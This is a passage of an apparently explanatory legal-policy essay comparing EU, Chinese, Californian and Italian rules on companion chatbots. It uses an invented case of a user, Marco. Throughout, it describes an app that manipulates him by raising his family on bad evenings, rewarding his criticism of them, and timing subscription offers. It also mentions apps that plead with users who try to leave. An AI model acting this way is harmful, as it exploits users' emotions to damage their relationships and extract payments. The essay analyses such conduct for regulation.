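3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. The techniques must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

In an invented case, Marco, a 34-year-old in Milan, talks to a companion app most evenings. The app never misstates anything about his family, but it mostly brings them up when he is already upset, and it is warmest when he criticises them. On the same evenings, it offers him a €20-a-month subscription. After six months, he remembers his family life accurately, but he has stopped calling his parents and pays for the subscription.

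Suppose a regulator also has the results of a six-month randomised trial in which a thousand people used the ordinary app and another thousand used a version without these tactics. In the first group, 12 per cent broke off contact with a close relative, compared with 7 per cent in the second, a difference of 5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 8). Thirty per cent of the first group subscribed, compared with 22 per cent of the second, a difference of 8 points (about 4 to 12).

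| What the regulator must show | Evidence | Can it be proved? |
|---|---|---|
| The app is on the market | The app's listing and Marco's payments | Yes |
| Manipulative technique | Logs show that the app raised his family on 60% of bad evenings and 10% of others. Altered copies of his chats get cooler replies when the criticism is removed | Probably |
| Distorted decisions | The trial, together with users' reasons for their decisions and the transcripts | Probably for users as a group, but not for Marco alone |
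| Significant harm | Clinical interviews, and a follow-up to see how long the estrangements last | Uncertain |
| Causal link | The trial, plus complaints and internal tests that should have warned the company | Probably, if the harm is established |

**Technique.** The Commission reads "purposefully" to cover manipulative behaviour that a system learned in training, for example because people rated it highly, even if nobody meant to manipulate Marco. If the behaviour was incidental, the company has a defence only if it took appropriate steps to prevent likely significant harm. The app's accuracy doesn't rule out manipulation. The Commission cites an EU court ruling that accurate information can mislead consumers, depending on how a company presents it.

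Colder feelings probably don't count as distortion without a change in behaviour. Marco's relevant decisions are to stop calling his parents and to subscribe. The trial shows that the tactics made such decisions more common, but not that they impaired anyone's judgement. The figures could look the same if the app had helped people recognise that a relative was mistreating them. The regulator should therefore ask users for their reasons, tell them about the timing, and see whether they would still make the same decision.

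The trial is also weak evidence about Marco. If the tactics only push people towards a break, about 7 in every 12 of the ordinary app's users who broke with a relative would have done so without them. The regulator generally doesn't need to prove the effect on Marco, because the Commission generally asks about the likely effect on an average member of the affected group. It allows authorities to consider a specific person instead when manipulation is highly personalised.

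**Harm.** A subscription of €240 a year is unlikely to count as significant harm by itself, but a long estrangement from one's parents might. The Commission considers how severe and widespread the harm is, how vulnerable the people are, and whether the harm lasts or can be reversed. One of its examples of psychological harm is a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to consequences such as suicidal behaviour. The ban doesn't cover a companion app that engages people through its human-like design but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Marco's case lies between these two examples, so the outcome could depend on the follow-up.

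Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission does not count loneliness as such a situation, although exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a).

If the regulator can't prove significant harm, EU consumer law may be easier to apply, at least to the subscription. The regulator would need to show only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and the rise in subscriptions from 22 to 30 per cent would be good evidence of that.

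### China's rules on human-like AI services

If Marco lived in Shanghai, the most relevant law would be the Interim Measures that five Chinese government agencies issued in April 2026, effective 15 July. They cover services that simulate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) includes a full English translation.

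Article 8 bans excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, "and" harming their real relationships. It isn't clear whether a regulator has to prove all three. Just Security treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives. On that reading, the trial's figures on family contact might be enough, together with evidence that the app catered to Marco excessively. If all three are required, the regulator would also need evidence of dependence, such as repeated failed attempts to stop using the app.

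Article 8 also bans using emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' lawful rights and interests. This could cover the subscription if the regulator can show that it was a bad purchase for Marco, for instance because he can't afford it. Article 10 prohibits companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Internal documents would be the best evidence of a breach, although a target for session length doesn't prove that the company wanted people to become dependent.

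The Measures also turn some of the product changes above into legal duties. When a user asks to leave, companies must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there. They must let users copy and delete their chat records, and must announce a service's closure, in advance where possible. These rules don't require companies to notify users when a companion's personality changes.

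A regulator in China wouldn't have to prove significant harm, but the fines are small. Unless another law sets a different penalty, a company that refuses to correct a problem, or whose case is serious, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan if people's lives, health or safety have suffered. The authorities can also stop the service, which may matter more to a large company.

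### California's law on companion chatbots

In California, the new law on companion chatbots, SB 243, would give Marco little protection. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), the text of the law, defines such a chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Marco's app clearly fits this definition, but for adults the law mainly requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm.

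The app could meet both requirements and still turn Marco against his family. SB 243 lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only if a violation injured them, and in this case the app hasn't violated the law. Marco might still have a claim under other laws, which SB 243 leaves in place.

An earlier version of the California bill would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular independent audits, according to a committee analysis published by the state Legislature. The Assembly later narrowed the bill and removed the audits. From July 2027, companies will have to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but people won't be able to tell from these figures whether an app damages relationships or makes users dependent.

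From January 2027, laws in Oregon and Washington will restrict certain manipulative tactics for minors but not for adults, according to Just Security. These tactics include reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment.

### Italy's fine for Replika's maker

Italy fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, so the fine is not a precedent for punishing emotional manipulation. The European Data Protection Board's *AI* lists the breaches and dates the decision to 10 April 2025.

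The Italian authority found that, until 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data and had no way to check their ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. Moldova's National Center for Personal Data Protection's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* lists the provisions Luka breached, including those on lawful and transparent processing, collecting no more data than necessary, and building privacy protections into a product. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*, Luka's privacy policy referred to contracts, consent and legal authorisation without specifying which justified each use of data.

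None of these findings establishes that Replika manipulated anyone or made them dependent. The authority did order Replika to suspend its service in Italy in February 2023, citing risks to children. Luka later had an age-verification system, but the authority still found several deficiencies in it.

Privacy law could still help in Marco's case. The authority could ask what legal basis the company has for using his private remarks about his family to time a sales offer, and whether the company told him about this use. The authority could answer both questions from logs and company documents, without proving that the app changed his feelings. But if the company had a valid legal basis and explained the practice clearly, Marco might have no remedy under the GDPR, even if the app had damaged his relationship with his parents.

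### Could these rules ban companionship that people want?

Adults who want a companion app and understand that it is a machine can lose it even when the law doesn't require this, as the removal of personas in China shows. The Measures ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, and they encourage companionship services for elderly people. Yet Doubao and Qwen, which had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026, removed all the personas that users had built, to the relief of some parents. Just Security reports that some of these personas were modelled on dead relatives.

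The companies may have overreacted, but that is a foreseeable result of a rule with unclear limits. Their response may not have reduced dependence much, because ByteDance, which makes Doubao, directed users to another of its apps, and smaller companion apps kept running. The Measures are less than three months old, so it is too early to know their effect on people's relationships.

The disagreement is partly about how far the state should protect adults from their own choices. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the draft Chinese rules with the laws of New York and California. She finds that under the American approach, users decide how far a relationship with an AI goes and live with the consequences, except in extreme situations such as suicide. The Chinese approach is based on the view that users are vulnerable and that the state should protect their social relationships.

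Respect for people's choices is a good argument against banning AI companions for adults, but a much weaker argument for allowing hidden tactics. When Marco chose the app, he did not choose to hear about his parents on his worst evenings, and a company could stop that timing without taking his companion away. A company could also let people who want a clingy character turn that behaviour on, as long as it never gets in the way of leaving or cancelling.

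### Are the rules too vague to enforce?

Critics have a stronger case here. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the Chinese Measures need clearer definitions and should set separate duties for companies that provide a service directly and companies that provide it indirectly. Just Security points out that a writing assistant can gradually become a confidant, and that the rules don't make clear how to classify it. Companies must assess the safety of their services, but the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence. The EU's term "significant harm" is also open to interpretation.

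Defenders can reply that many laws use broad terms, which authorities and courts make more precise over time. The European Commission already draws on consumer law to interpret the ban on manipulation. But clarifying the terms takes years, and in the meantime cautious companies may remove harmless features while less cautious ones keep harmful tactics.

Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by adding narrow duties that are easy to test, such as China's rule against obstructing users from leaving. An auditor could send an app 300 varied goodbyes. If 1 per cent of the app's replies obstructed users from leaving, the auditor would have only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no such reply (0.99 to the power of 300). A company would know what the regulator will look for and could run the same test before release.

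But narrow rules are easier to evade. If a rule bans an app from pleading with users after they say goodbye, the company could train the app to detect when they are about to leave and plead one message earlier. A regulator would still need a broader ban to stop that, along with evidence from trials showing how the new tactic affects people.
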